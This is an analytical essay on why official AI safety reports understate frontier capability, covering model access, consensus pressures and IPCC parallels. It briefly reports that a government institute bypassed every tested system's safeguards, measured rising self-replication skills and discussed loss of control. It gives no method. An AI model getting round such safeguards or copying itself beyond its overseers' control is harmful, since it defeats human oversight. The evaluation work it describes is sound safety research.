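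The UK government wrote on its web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It also wrote that industry leaders gave valuable input, which the writers included where needed. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a comment that changes the text has influenced it. The government presumably meant that companies could suggest changes but not insist on them.

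The separation was fairly strict for the people most involved in writing the text. Pascale Fung, a senior adviser in 2025, contributed only before she took a job at Meta, according to a note beside her name. The separation was looser for government nominees, since Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

The UN panel includes company staff. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and a professor at Stanford. These four make up a tenth of the panel. A few other members work for smaller companies or for Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models.

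Having Google employees on the panel doesn't give it access to every unreleased model. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google's staff have no more right than a professor to see what Anthropic is testing. To cover the whole frontier, a panel would need members from every leading developer, and their employers would have to let them discuss unreleased models.

### What developers choose to share

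According to the United Nations panel, only developers have a full view of their own models, and they also design most of the safety tests those models must pass. Beyond the disclosures that some laws require, government experts mainly get the test data that developers choose to give them. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess to a common standard. Without such a system, it writes, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

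The panel's only source for this passage is the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so the passage isn't independent confirmation of that report. Still, the point is hard to dispute, because nobody outside a company can test a model that the company keeps on its own computers.

Outsiders also lack deep access, meaning access to a model's internal workings. With ordinary access, a tester sends a model questions and reads its answers. The panel describes a method in which researchers train a small program on the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators can use this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity.

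Researchers can inspect open models without asking permission, because anyone can download and modify them, but these models are weaker than the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, uses data from other organisations to estimate the gap at four to eight months. The longer estimate comes from METR's time horizons and is an upper bound. With the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every four to seven months, an eight-month gap means the best closed models could complete tasks 2.2 to 4 times as long. A report that relied only on models its writers could fully inspect would already be behind the best closed models when drafting began.

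### How long a model stays out of reach

The earlier formula for the gap between a report and current capability covered only what public evidence could support. To include private models, let I(t) be the capability of the best model inside any company at date t. With C, R, c and r as before,

I(r) − R = [I(r) − C(r)] + [C(r) − C(c)] + [C(c) − R].

The gap between government reports and frontier AI capability has three parts: what outsiders can't yet know, staleness, and understatement. Better access to the newest models would shrink the first part. It would reduce staleness only if evaluators could publish their findings and the report's writers could add them before publication.

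No outsider can measure I(t), but the time between a model's first announcement and its release is a minimum for how long the company had the model internally.

| Model | First announcement or disclosure | Later access or testing | Days between | Growth in time horizon over that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | Public release, 16 April 2025 | 117 | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
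| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, with access for selected organisations | METR's estimate, 8 May 2026 | 31 | 1.1 to 1.2 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | No later than 7 August 2026 | Selected customers, from 3 September 2026 | At least 27 | 1.1 to 1.2 times |

The last column again uses doubling times of seven and four months. The Mythos date is the date of the Anthropic technical report cited by the United Nations panel. Reuters reported that OpenAI was already assessing the unreleased Astra model on 7 August (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). AFP reported the start of access (*OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

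The three rows measure somewhat different things. Only the o3 period ends with a public release. The Mythos row shows how long readers waited for one independent measurement, though the selected organisations could use the model from the first day. All three periods leave out the time a company had a working model before disclosing it, which may be the longest part.

Even so, the visible delays are short compared with how long a report stays in use. The 117-day delay for o3 was less than half the time between the 2025 edition's publication and its first Key Update. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI test, published an independent result on the day o3 was announced. Outsiders also had OpenAI's early scores during the delay, but they had no information about how o3 handled open-ended work.

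Much of the lag involved models that anyone could use, so private access would not have prevented it. The main time-horizon figure in the 2026 edition matches GPT-5, which had been public for six months, and many academic researchers test models well behind the best public one.

Access matters more when the public version of a model differs from the one its developer can use. The UK AI Security Institute sometimes tests models with different safeguards from those on the public version, which is important for research on cyber attacks and biological weapons. An outside researcher who asks a public model for help with an attack may learn only that it refuses, not what it could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

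### Do company staff make better forecasts?

If working for an AI company gives people a clearer view of where the technology is heading, their forecasts should differ from those of academics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It describes the first three rounds of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of 339 experts, of whom 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. They answered questions about AI progress, scientific discovery, and the use and social effects of AI.

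Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four groups, and the gaps they did find were small and rarely statistically significant. On this evidence, replacing the academics who write official reports with people from industry would not have made the forecasts much bolder.

But the survey is a weak test of whether access to unreleased models helps. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chip maker Nvidia. The others had no obvious way to see a frontier model before its release, and some of the 20 may not have had early access either.

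A rough calculation shows how large a difference the survey could have missed. Suppose a researcher compares the average forecasts of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members, and that individual forecasts have a standard deviation of s. The smallest true difference that the researcher would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With 76 people in each group, the smallest difference this survey could reliably detect is 0.45 standard deviations. For the 20 people at leading companies compared with the other 319 experts, it is 0.65. Access to the newest models could therefore have a moderate effect on forecasts without showing up reliably in the results.

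The heads of the leading AI companies expected much faster progress than the panel. Murphy and colleagues note that these leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave only a 23% chance to the survey's "rapid" scenario for 2030, the closest match to those predictions, and a 28% chance to a scenario in which progress nearly stops.

Executives may have been more optimistic because they had seen better models. But they also had investors to persuade, and people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to start an AI company. Ordinary industry staff and academics did not clearly differ in their optimism, which makes access to better models a less convincing explanation, though executives may see results that most of their employees don't.

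AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, an older comparison, found larger gaps. In predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 among people working on artificial general intelligence and 2051 among other AI researchers. Futurists were the most optimistic, with a median of 2031. AI Impacts points out that such gaps can arise even if no group knows more than the others, because the people most optimistic about a field choose to enter it.

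Those groups differ by field rather than by employer, so the 18-year gap between the two kinds of researcher isn't evidence about company access. AI Impacts also found little difference between computer scientists and other academics in a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, though it had not studied that evidence in detail. All such surveys have further weaknesses, among which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists respondent selection and question framing.

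Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%. Which experts write a report could therefore matter much more than whether they come from a university or a company.

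The groups also shared at least some of their errors. By spring 2026, models had already passed the FrontierMath score that the groups forecast for 2030. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers a later round on how AI will change AI research, the Forecasting Research Institute judged from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Company staff should have had their greatest advantage on that subject, because they can watch their colleagues use AI to build the next model. A separate score for the 20 people at leading companies would be more useful than another comparison of whole professions.

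### An institute that tests models before release

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested more than 30 frontier models by late 2025, some of them before release. Because it has this access and its own tests in fields such as cyber security, biology and chemistry, it doesn't have to wait for academic papers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contained evidence that few outsiders could have produced. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the institute's software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed over 40%. Success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

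The institute was much less successful at judging the speed of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete half the time was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months. Newer models then did better than either trend predicted, as the institute explained in a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

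The revision matters a lot to anyone planning a year ahead. After twelve months, models could complete cyber tasks 2.8 times as long if the doubling time is eight months, or 5.9 times as long if it is 4.7 months. An official who had planned around the slower estimate would have had to double the expected task length three months later.

In the body of its report, the institute called eight months "an estimated upper bound", so the true doubling time could be shorter. The later estimate doesn't contradict that. But the executive summary says only that the length of tasks is doubling "roughly every eight months", so someone who read only the summary would have mistaken the upper bound for a best estimate.

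The institute also explained why it might have underestimated both the level and the speed of progress. It often could not train models further for a specific task, did not give them as much computing power as they could use, and did not always build special software to help them. In late 2024, the best such software raised average success on SWE-bench, the set of real programming problems, by almost 40% compared with a basic setup.

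Another problem with the trend was that, for some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later, improved version but plotted the result at the original release date. If a company released a model in March and improved it in September, for example, plotting the September score in March would make the older model look too strong for its age and make later progress look slower than it was.

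Early access doesn't help much with these problems. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, testing a model a month before release gives the institute advance notice of about 16% growth. To notice that progress has sped up, the institute needs results from several new models and has to decide how much weight to give them against two years of older results. A forecaster who uses only public scores has to make the same choice.

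The institute's report covered models released up to October 2025, but the most precise figures in its text for software and cyber tasks described performance in mid-2025 and were about six months old at publication. The report came out just after the evidence cut-off for the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

Access may have helped the institute, but we can't compare it with a version of itself that had none. The institute also revised its estimate within three months, in February 2026. That same month, Bengio and colleagues published projections that used a seven-month doubling time. The comparison is loose because they were projecting a different measure, the 80% horizon for software tasks. But it suggests that a team that runs its own tests all year can notice a change sooner than one that summarises published work. Access may have helped less than having permanent staff who test every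 major model.

### Ways to widen access, and what they cost

More countries could set up their own testing institutes. The United Nations panel suggests national and regional ones, partly to build expertise in countries that lack it. National institutes would be expensive and hard to staff, and developers are unlikely to give early access to dozens of them. Regional institutes that share their results would be more realistic.

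Outsiders would find such an institute's results harder to check than a university's. The UK institute doesn't name models or companies in its trends report, because it wants to show general progress without ranking products. It also withholds details of its most dangerous tests to prevent misuse. Both choices are reasonable, but a report that cites these results can't give the model's name and test date, and other researchers can't repeat the tests.

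The institute could partly solve this problem by publishing a few basic facts on the day a model comes out, such as the model's name, the test date and a score for each broad field. The tasks could stay secret. Writers of official reports would then have a recent source to cite, but companies might be less willing to share a model early if the institute would publish a poor safety result on launch day.

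Access also depends on staying on good terms with the companies. An institute that publishes embarrassing findings may worry that it will get the next model later, or not at all. The UK institute reported, without naming companies, that it broke through every system's safeguards. This suggests that it doesn't hide bad news, but no single developer had much reason to object.

Another option, which the United Nations panel suggests, is technical secondments, in which specialists work temporarily for a regulator. An engineer from an AI developer could tell officials which tests are out of date and which published scores to distrust, but may also own shares in the company, expect to return to it and be bound by confidentiality. Academics on secondment to a testing institute would have fewer conflicts of interest, but would learn less about what happens inside the companies.

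Having company staff on a panel raises similar doubts. In its executive summary, the United Nations panel uses AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, to show how AI helps science. A research leader from Google DeepMind is among the authors. AlphaFold is an obvious example that the panel would probably have chosen anyway, but a suspicious reader can't be sure. The members disclose their financial interests, which tells readers about the conflict but doesn't remove it.

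Confidential briefings would be cheaper and quicker. A developer could show its latest results to a report's chair and lead writers a few weeks before publication, if they agreed to keep the details secret. But the writers could not cite what they saw, and reviewers could not check it. Intelligence agencies have the same problem with secret sources, as the Iraq estimate showed.

Writers could still use briefings for the narrow purpose of asking a developer whether any of the draft's claims about what AI *cannot* do are about to become false. They could then remove or soften the doubtful claims without having to publish any they couldn't support. This would give the developer some influence over the text, so the report should name the companies that gave briefings and list the passages that changed as a result.

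Secretariat staff may already face a version of this problem. The 2026 edition's secretariat list includes nine people from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila. They could learn from colleagues that a new model has made a passage out of date, but the writers would still need a source they could cite.

Evaluators embedded in a company would go further, because they could follow a model through its development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

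The value of these pledges to official reports depends on their terms. Evaluators would need to see models that the company uses only internally, run tests they choose themselves and publish without the company's approval. If the company pays them, or can end the arrangement when it dislikes a finding, readers will have good reason to doubt favourable results. Evaluators who spend months alongside a development team may also come to share its assumptions.

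There is already some evidence that outside investigators can make an official text more current. The UN panel's quick brief on the Hugging Face attack was able to use detailed findings about how the agents behaved because METR and Redwood had been free to publish them.

Voluntary arrangements last only as long as the companies want them to. A law could require developers to give evaluators access before release, much as regulators examine new medicines before they go on sale. But the United Nations panel notes that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so only the American and Chinese governments could easily enforce such a law against most developers. Officials elsewhere might still have to wait for one of those governments to share the results.

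## How the need for agreement and the fear of alarmism shape the wording

Even if experts could test every new model, they would still have to agree on how to describe it. A large group will agree on few strong statements, simply because every member has to accept each one. Members may also avoid strong claims to protect their reputations, if critics punish a false alarm more than a failure to warn of a real risk. Either would lead a report to understate AI capability, even if it were published on the day of its evidence cut-off.

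### The lowest view in the room

Suppose five experts estimate the longest task that the best AI model can usually complete, measured by how long a person would take to do it. Their answers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. The median is 4 hours, but if everyone must accept the wording, the group can't publish "at least 4 hours", because two of the five think that is too high. The strongest minimum that all five accept is "at least 1 hour". They could also agree on "between 1 and 16 hours", but a range that wide is of little use to an official.

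The problem gets worse as the group grows. Measure the estimates in doublings, so that going from 2 hours to 4 counts as one step, and assume that experts' views follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling. The lowest of n views then lies below the middle by an average of

D(n) = ∫ n z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z, and the integral runs over all values of z. (The formula gives the distance from the middle to the highest view, which is the same by symmetry.) The table assumes a middle view of 4 hours. Its last column converts the shortfall into months of progress, using doubling times of four and seven months.

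| Members who must all agree | Lowest view, in doublings below the middle | Resulting "at least" figure | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 1 hour 47 minutes | 5–8 months |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 6–11 months |
| 40 | 2.2 | 54 minutes | 9–15 months |
| 100 | 2.5 | 42 minutes | 10–18 months |

A panel of 40 that needed unanimity would therefore describe AI roughly as it was 9 to 15 months earlier, even with no delay in drafting. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report was similarly out of date, 14 months past its cut-off, when the next full edition came out.

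Real panels have milder rules. The United Nations panel needs only "broad consensus". It has not put a number on "broad", but if 36 of the 40 members must accept a sentence, the fifth-lowest view sets the limit, which is on average 1.2 doublings below the middle view. Letting four people disagree helps about as much as cutting the panel from 40 members to five. If two thirds are enough, the shortfall is only 0.4 doublings, and the panel could write "at least 3 hours". In the International AI Safety Report, the chair can settle a dispute himself, so one doubter can't force weaker wording.

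Experts also read the same studies and talk to each other, which brings their views closer together. If the standard deviation of their views is half a doubling, every shortfall in the table halves. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's co-chair, told the General Assembly that members from different countries had found it "remarkably easy" to agree on the overwhelming majority of issues, according to UN Transcripts. If so, the panel's shortfall was small on most subjects.

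The need for agreement has little effect on how reports present measurements. A sceptic can accept the sentence "METR estimates a time horizon of about two hours" without believing that AI is much use for two-hour jobs, because the sentence only reports what METR found. Bengio and colleagues printed METR's results in 2026 without reducing them to the lowest figure any reviewer would accept. The need for agreement affects forecasts more, along with judgments about things nobody has measured, such as how far an ordinary office could rely on AI agents.

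### Forecasts too wide to be wrong

The International AI Safety Report's general forecasts are as broad as "between 1 and 16 hours", and almost nothing short of AI getting worse could have proved them wrong. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that progress in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and that there was little expert consensus on which was most likely.

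The 2026 edition illustrates this range with four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
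| Progress continues | Does many professional digital tasks that might take people a month | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

A four-hour task and a working month of 160 hours are more than five doublings apart, and the fourth scenario goes even further. The first scenario nearly describes the AI of May 2026, when METR's best 80% time horizon had already reached three hours. That makes sense for a scenario in which progress stops, but it means the bottom of the range gave little information about the future.

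Much of the spread between the four scenarios reflects real uncertainty, and a single author could reasonably have drawn the same four. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Compounded over four years, the two ends of that estimate differ by a factor of 81. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts who didn't have to agree with anyone also gave widely different answers.

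But a single author would probably also have said which scenario seemed most likely. The need for agreement may have removed estimates of likelihood more than it widened the range of scenarios. The 2025 edition has the same weakness in its summary of loss of control, the danger that AI systems might operate beyond anyone's power to stop them. Bengio reports that some experts consider this implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because it would be so severe. This summary would be equally true whether 5% or 95% of experts considered loss of control implausible.

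In a pilot study available in 2026 and cited by Bengio and colleagues, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20%, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These figures appear in the body of the report, but the executive summary says only that dramatic acceleration is plausible, so someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether that means 8% or 50%.

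### Why an expert might hold back

The need for agreement weakens statements about AI's limits as much as statements about its abilities. The five experts would all accept the mildest statement of a limit, "AI cannot usually complete tasks longer than 16 hours". The need for agreement therefore can't easily explain why a report would overstate AI's limits, as the 2026 edition arguably did when it listed mathematics that requires "novel insight" among the things AI can't do. Experts' concern for their reputations could explain it, if they expect a false dramatic claim to hurt them more than a false reassuring one.

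Suppose an author thinks that a dramatic claim has a probability p of being true. Let A be the cost to the author of publishing it if it is false, and B the cost of leaving it out if it is true. Publishing is the better choice for the author if (1 − p)A is less than pB, which means that

p > A / (A + B).

If a false alarm and a missed warning are equally bad for the author, the author publishes any claim that is more likely true than false. If a false alarm is nine times as bad, the author waits until the claim is 90% likely to be true. Claims that are 50% to 90% likely are left out, although most of them are true. For an official who has to prepare for a danger, a missed warning may be worse than a false alarm, and the official may want to hear about a 20% chance.

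In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, argued that such pressures kept climate scientists quiet. He believed that the sea would probably rise by more than a metre this century if greenhouse gas emissions kept growing. In a court case between car makers and California's air regulator, a lawyer asked him to name glaciologists who publicly agreed. He couldn't immediately name one, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations and emails with the relevant scientists.

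Hansen called his explanation the "John Mercer effect". Mercer had warned in 1978 that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. According to Hansen, other scientists treated Mercer's critics as more authoritative, and the cautious scientists seemed to have more success getting research funding. Hansen also wrote that the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his work after he published a paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels.

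His evidence was mostly personal, and he admitted that he couldn't see how to prove that scientists were holding back. A department can refuse money for many reasons, and scientists may have trusted Mercer's critics because their arguments were better. The most useful evidence came from a conference in the late 1980s, where participants told the journalist Richard Kerr that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably begun. They were uncomfortable that Hansen was telling Congress things they were "reluctant to say" themselves. This suggests that scientists' public and private views differed, though the evidence comes from a few people at one meeting.

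### What the IPCC left out

The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out possible rapid changes in how the ice sheets flow into the sea, because the models couldn't represent them. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) uses this as its main example of how agreement can hide extreme outcomes. It argues that governments had already accepted the basic science and now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus.

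Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. According to excerpts in Grist, he and his colleagues pointed out that the upper limit for sea-level rise this century was lower than in the previous assessment, even though new observations had shown that the ice models were inadequate. The chapters explained the limitations, but in the summaries for policymakers the caveats were "often cryptic or lost entirely". IEEE Spectrum also reported that IPCC authors sometimes omit hotly debated items to get their main points across. A group that can't agree on a number can therefore publish a low minimum, a wide range or nothing at all.

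Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC's work on physical science, and colleagues from the IPCC team called some of these statements misleading in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed to passages in the summary that did mention the ice. Their critics, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, replied in *Response* (2008) that a few sentences of explanation don't make up for a prominent table of numbers that omits the main uncertainty.

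The IPCC's authors also had a scientific reason for their choice. Hansen quotes Richard Alley, a glaciologist and lead author, who said that many people had wanted the team to extrapolate but "we don't know enough to give an answer". Hansen's own example shows why they hesitated. He assumed the ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level in the decade from 2005 and that this amount would double every decade, which gave about five metres by the end of the century. He conceded that he couldn't prove the ten-year doubling time.

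In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and said it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres. The 2007 upper limit of 59 centimetres now looks too low for that case because it left out the fastest process, but the boldest expert's figure of five metres looks far too high.

The 2007 assessment could have avoided much of the trouble by presenting its figures as a probable minimum. *Climate change prediction* (2013), in which Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues examined the decision, reports that this option was considered. It would have required only a phrase and committed nobody to a number for the ice. The UN's AI panel did much the same with its old result on AI research engineering.

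### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues went further than Hansen by comparing predictions with what happened. They argued that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They called the resulting tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

Some IPCC projections understated climate change. In 2001 the IPCC predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any of the models in the 2007 assessment had simulated. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release.

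Temperature predictions, probably the best-known in climate science, fit this pattern less well. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis by Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the IPCC's first assessment had predicted more warming than occurred and that the next three, taken together, were about right. On hurricanes, the IPCC's claims were slightly stronger than those of a later expert group. If a general dislike of drama had shaped every forecast, the temperature predictions should have been too low as well. Missing physics is a simpler explanation for the errors about ice, and Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that each case could have several causes.

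They also heard from people who took part in official assessments. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, said that each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought that industry's attacks on Ben Santer, a lead author of the 1995 report, had made later authors more careful.

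Brysse and colleagues describe an earlier false alarm and the criticism that followed. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a severe ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of a chemical that destroys ozone, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in 2011.

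The interviews and the ozone case make it plausible that fear of criticism affects what experts write. But a few interviews can't show how much it changed a forecast, and the researchers note that the cases they reviewed are a small part of all climate projections. The error was large for sea level and small or absent for temperature, so a reader can't add a fixed correction to every cautious official figure.

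Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger in groups than in individuals. Soon after the 2007 assessment, several individual scientists published estimates of sea level rise of up to two metres. This gives the suspicion some support, but the scientists who choose to publish on their own may also be the ones with the most striking estimates.

### Caution in the AI reports

When the UN's AI panel published its report in July 2026, Ressa said the panel had deliberately taken a cautious approach and had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. She had been more explicit two weeks earlier, when she told the General Assembly that "consensus has a cost" and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the UN Transcripts record.

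Ressa also said that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". For the five experts, the centre is 4 hours and the floor is 1 hour, so a report that gave the central view wouldn't understate what the group believed. Ressa may have meant that the panel reached a middle position on most questions and dropped the most worrying claims. She added that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The panel had a tight deadline, so it may have run out of time for some of them.

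Ressa's remark is limited evidence of understatement. She gave no example of a finding that the panel had weakened or left out. She was speaking about concern, which covers risks to children, democracy and human rights as well as capability. She was also urging governments to act, and telling them that the situation is worse than the panel could agree to say is an effective way to do that. Comparing early drafts with the published text would provide much better evidence.

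AI researchers may also have less reason than climate scientists to fear overstating capability. If an author claims in January that models can complete tasks twice as long as they really can, a doubling time of four to seven months will make the claim true between May and August. By contrast, an exaggerated claim about how fast ice is melting may take decades to come true. The same reasoning doesn't apply to predictions of harm, because a more capable model won't necessarily cause the predicted disaster.

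### The charge that the reports exaggerate

Some critics think experts are too alarmist. Climate sceptics have long accused scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding, as Brysse and colleagues describe. Critics have another reason to be suspicious about AI, because companies can benefit commercially when people believe their models are powerful enough to be dangerous. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released that version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

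The International AI Safety Report's focus on risk also gives it a darker tone than a general survey would have. Bengio wrote that the benefits of general-purpose AI were "vast" but outside the 2025 edition's scope. The next edition concentrated on risks at the frontier, where the evidence is thinnest. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk doesn't mean it is likely or severe, but a reader of eight sections on different risks may still get that impression.

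Some of the evidence is open to the same objection. The 2026 edition's key developments include the extra safeguards against biological weapons that companies put on new models. The safeguards were a sensible precaution, but they don't show that the models would help anyone make such a weapon. Bengio and colleagues also write that test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. A chapter that uses high test scores as evidence of serious danger could therefore exaggerate the danger, even if every score is correct or out of date.

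Bengio and colleagues did include evidence that makes AI sound less alarming. They reported no effect on overall employment so far, wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control, and presented the views of economists who expect new jobs to replace those that AI eliminates. These choices suggest that they were not trying to frighten readers, though the tone can change when a report reaches the press. On the day Ressa described the UN panel's caution, The National also quoted her as saying that the world "can no longer say we did not know".

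A report can understate AI's capabilities and overstate its dangers at the same time. Most of the capability statements that can be checked against later results have turned out too low, but far fewer statements about danger can be checked. For example, the United Nations panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and neither a disaster nor ten years without one would show whether that judgment was fair. Fear of sounding alarmist is therefore a plausible cause of understatement in the AI reports, but nobody has shown that it is a large one.

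### Writing the disagreement down

Recording dissent is the most direct way to fix the lowest-view problem. The five experts could write "about 4 hours; one member estimates 1 hour and another 16". The main text would then give the middle view, and nobody would have to endorse a number they rejected.

The procedures for the International AI Safety Report permit dissent notes and require the report to explain where and why experts disagree. The United Nations panel has a mandate to document disagreement as well as consensus. In practice, the summaries of both editions of the International AI Safety Report mostly attribute one view to "some" experts and another to "others". The 2025 edition says that its contributors still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", but that statement doesn't include how many people held each view.

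A named dissent in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) can put a minority view and its reasons on record, but it is easily lost. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau was right to dissent on the nuclear programme, and anyone with access to the classified text could read its reasons. But the public version that the CIA released that October left out the bureau's dissent and reduced the dispute over the aluminium tubes to a remark about what "some" specialists believed. Most readers will see a dissent only if it appears in the summary, beside the claim it disputes.

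Dissent notes have other drawbacks. A company that opposes regulation could quote the one member who estimated 1 hour and ignore the other four. Governments may also find it easier to dismiss a report that shows disagreement, which would weaken the authority they wanted from a joint report. Members who work for a ministry or depend on public grants may not want their names beside an unpopular view.

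An anonymous poll would avoid some of these problems. Each member would submit an estimate before drafting began, and the report would print the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers. With a median of 4 hours and a standard deviation of one doubling, that range would run from about 2.5 to 6.4 hours, however many people took part. A range that included all 40 answers would typically run from 54 minutes to 18 hours. Kerr's sources imagined a secret ballot, which would have worked in much the same way. A secretariat could organise one in a week, but it would still have to write questions precise enough for 40 specialists to answer, and many of the specialists would be guessing outside their own fields.

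### Putting numbers on the forecasts

Vague words can hide a disagreement even from the people who chose them. A 1951 National Intelligence Estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the board responsible for the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

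One solution is to give words fixed meanings, as the IPCC does when it uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. Another is to print the number itself, which also lets readers check the forecasts afterwards. A common measure is the Brier score,

B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a panel had given the four OECD scenarios equal chances of 25%. It would score 0.75 whatever happened. If it had given them 10%, 25%, 45% and 20%, it would score 0.42 if progress continued at its current rate and 1.12 if progress stalled. The second forecast tells an official more, but it can also fail more badly.

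A committee has reason to avoid numerical probabilities, because journalists and politicians may treat a 20% chance as a prediction that something won't happen, and then call the panel wrong if it does. A number can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Both problems are manageable if the committee prints the spread of opinion beside the median and readers judge a series of forecasts instead of one.

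The 2026 edition avoided the need for agreement by using outside forecasts. Bengio and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and presented its results as the views of the people it had surveyed, so the writers could publish a number without defending it as their own. In the median scenario of one forecast, AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, which anyone will be able to compare with the actual figure.

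Commissioned forecasts can be wrong, and the experts' FrontierMath figures proved too low within months. The error was embarrassing but useful to officials, who could see its direction and rough size. They could not have learned this from the phrase "anything from slow to extremely rapid". The secretariat could now commission new forecasts for each update, though it would have to pay for them and define the questions carefully.

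The OECD report leaves an obvious gap by giving no probabilities for its four scenarios. Assigning them is feasible, since the Forecasting Research Institute had already asked experts how likely different speeds of AI progress were by 2030. The scenario descriptions would need more precise tests, because people could argue for years about whether AI had become "comparable to expert collaborators". A fixed set of month-long tasks with a required success rate would be easier to judge, but it would leave out much of what a good colleague does.

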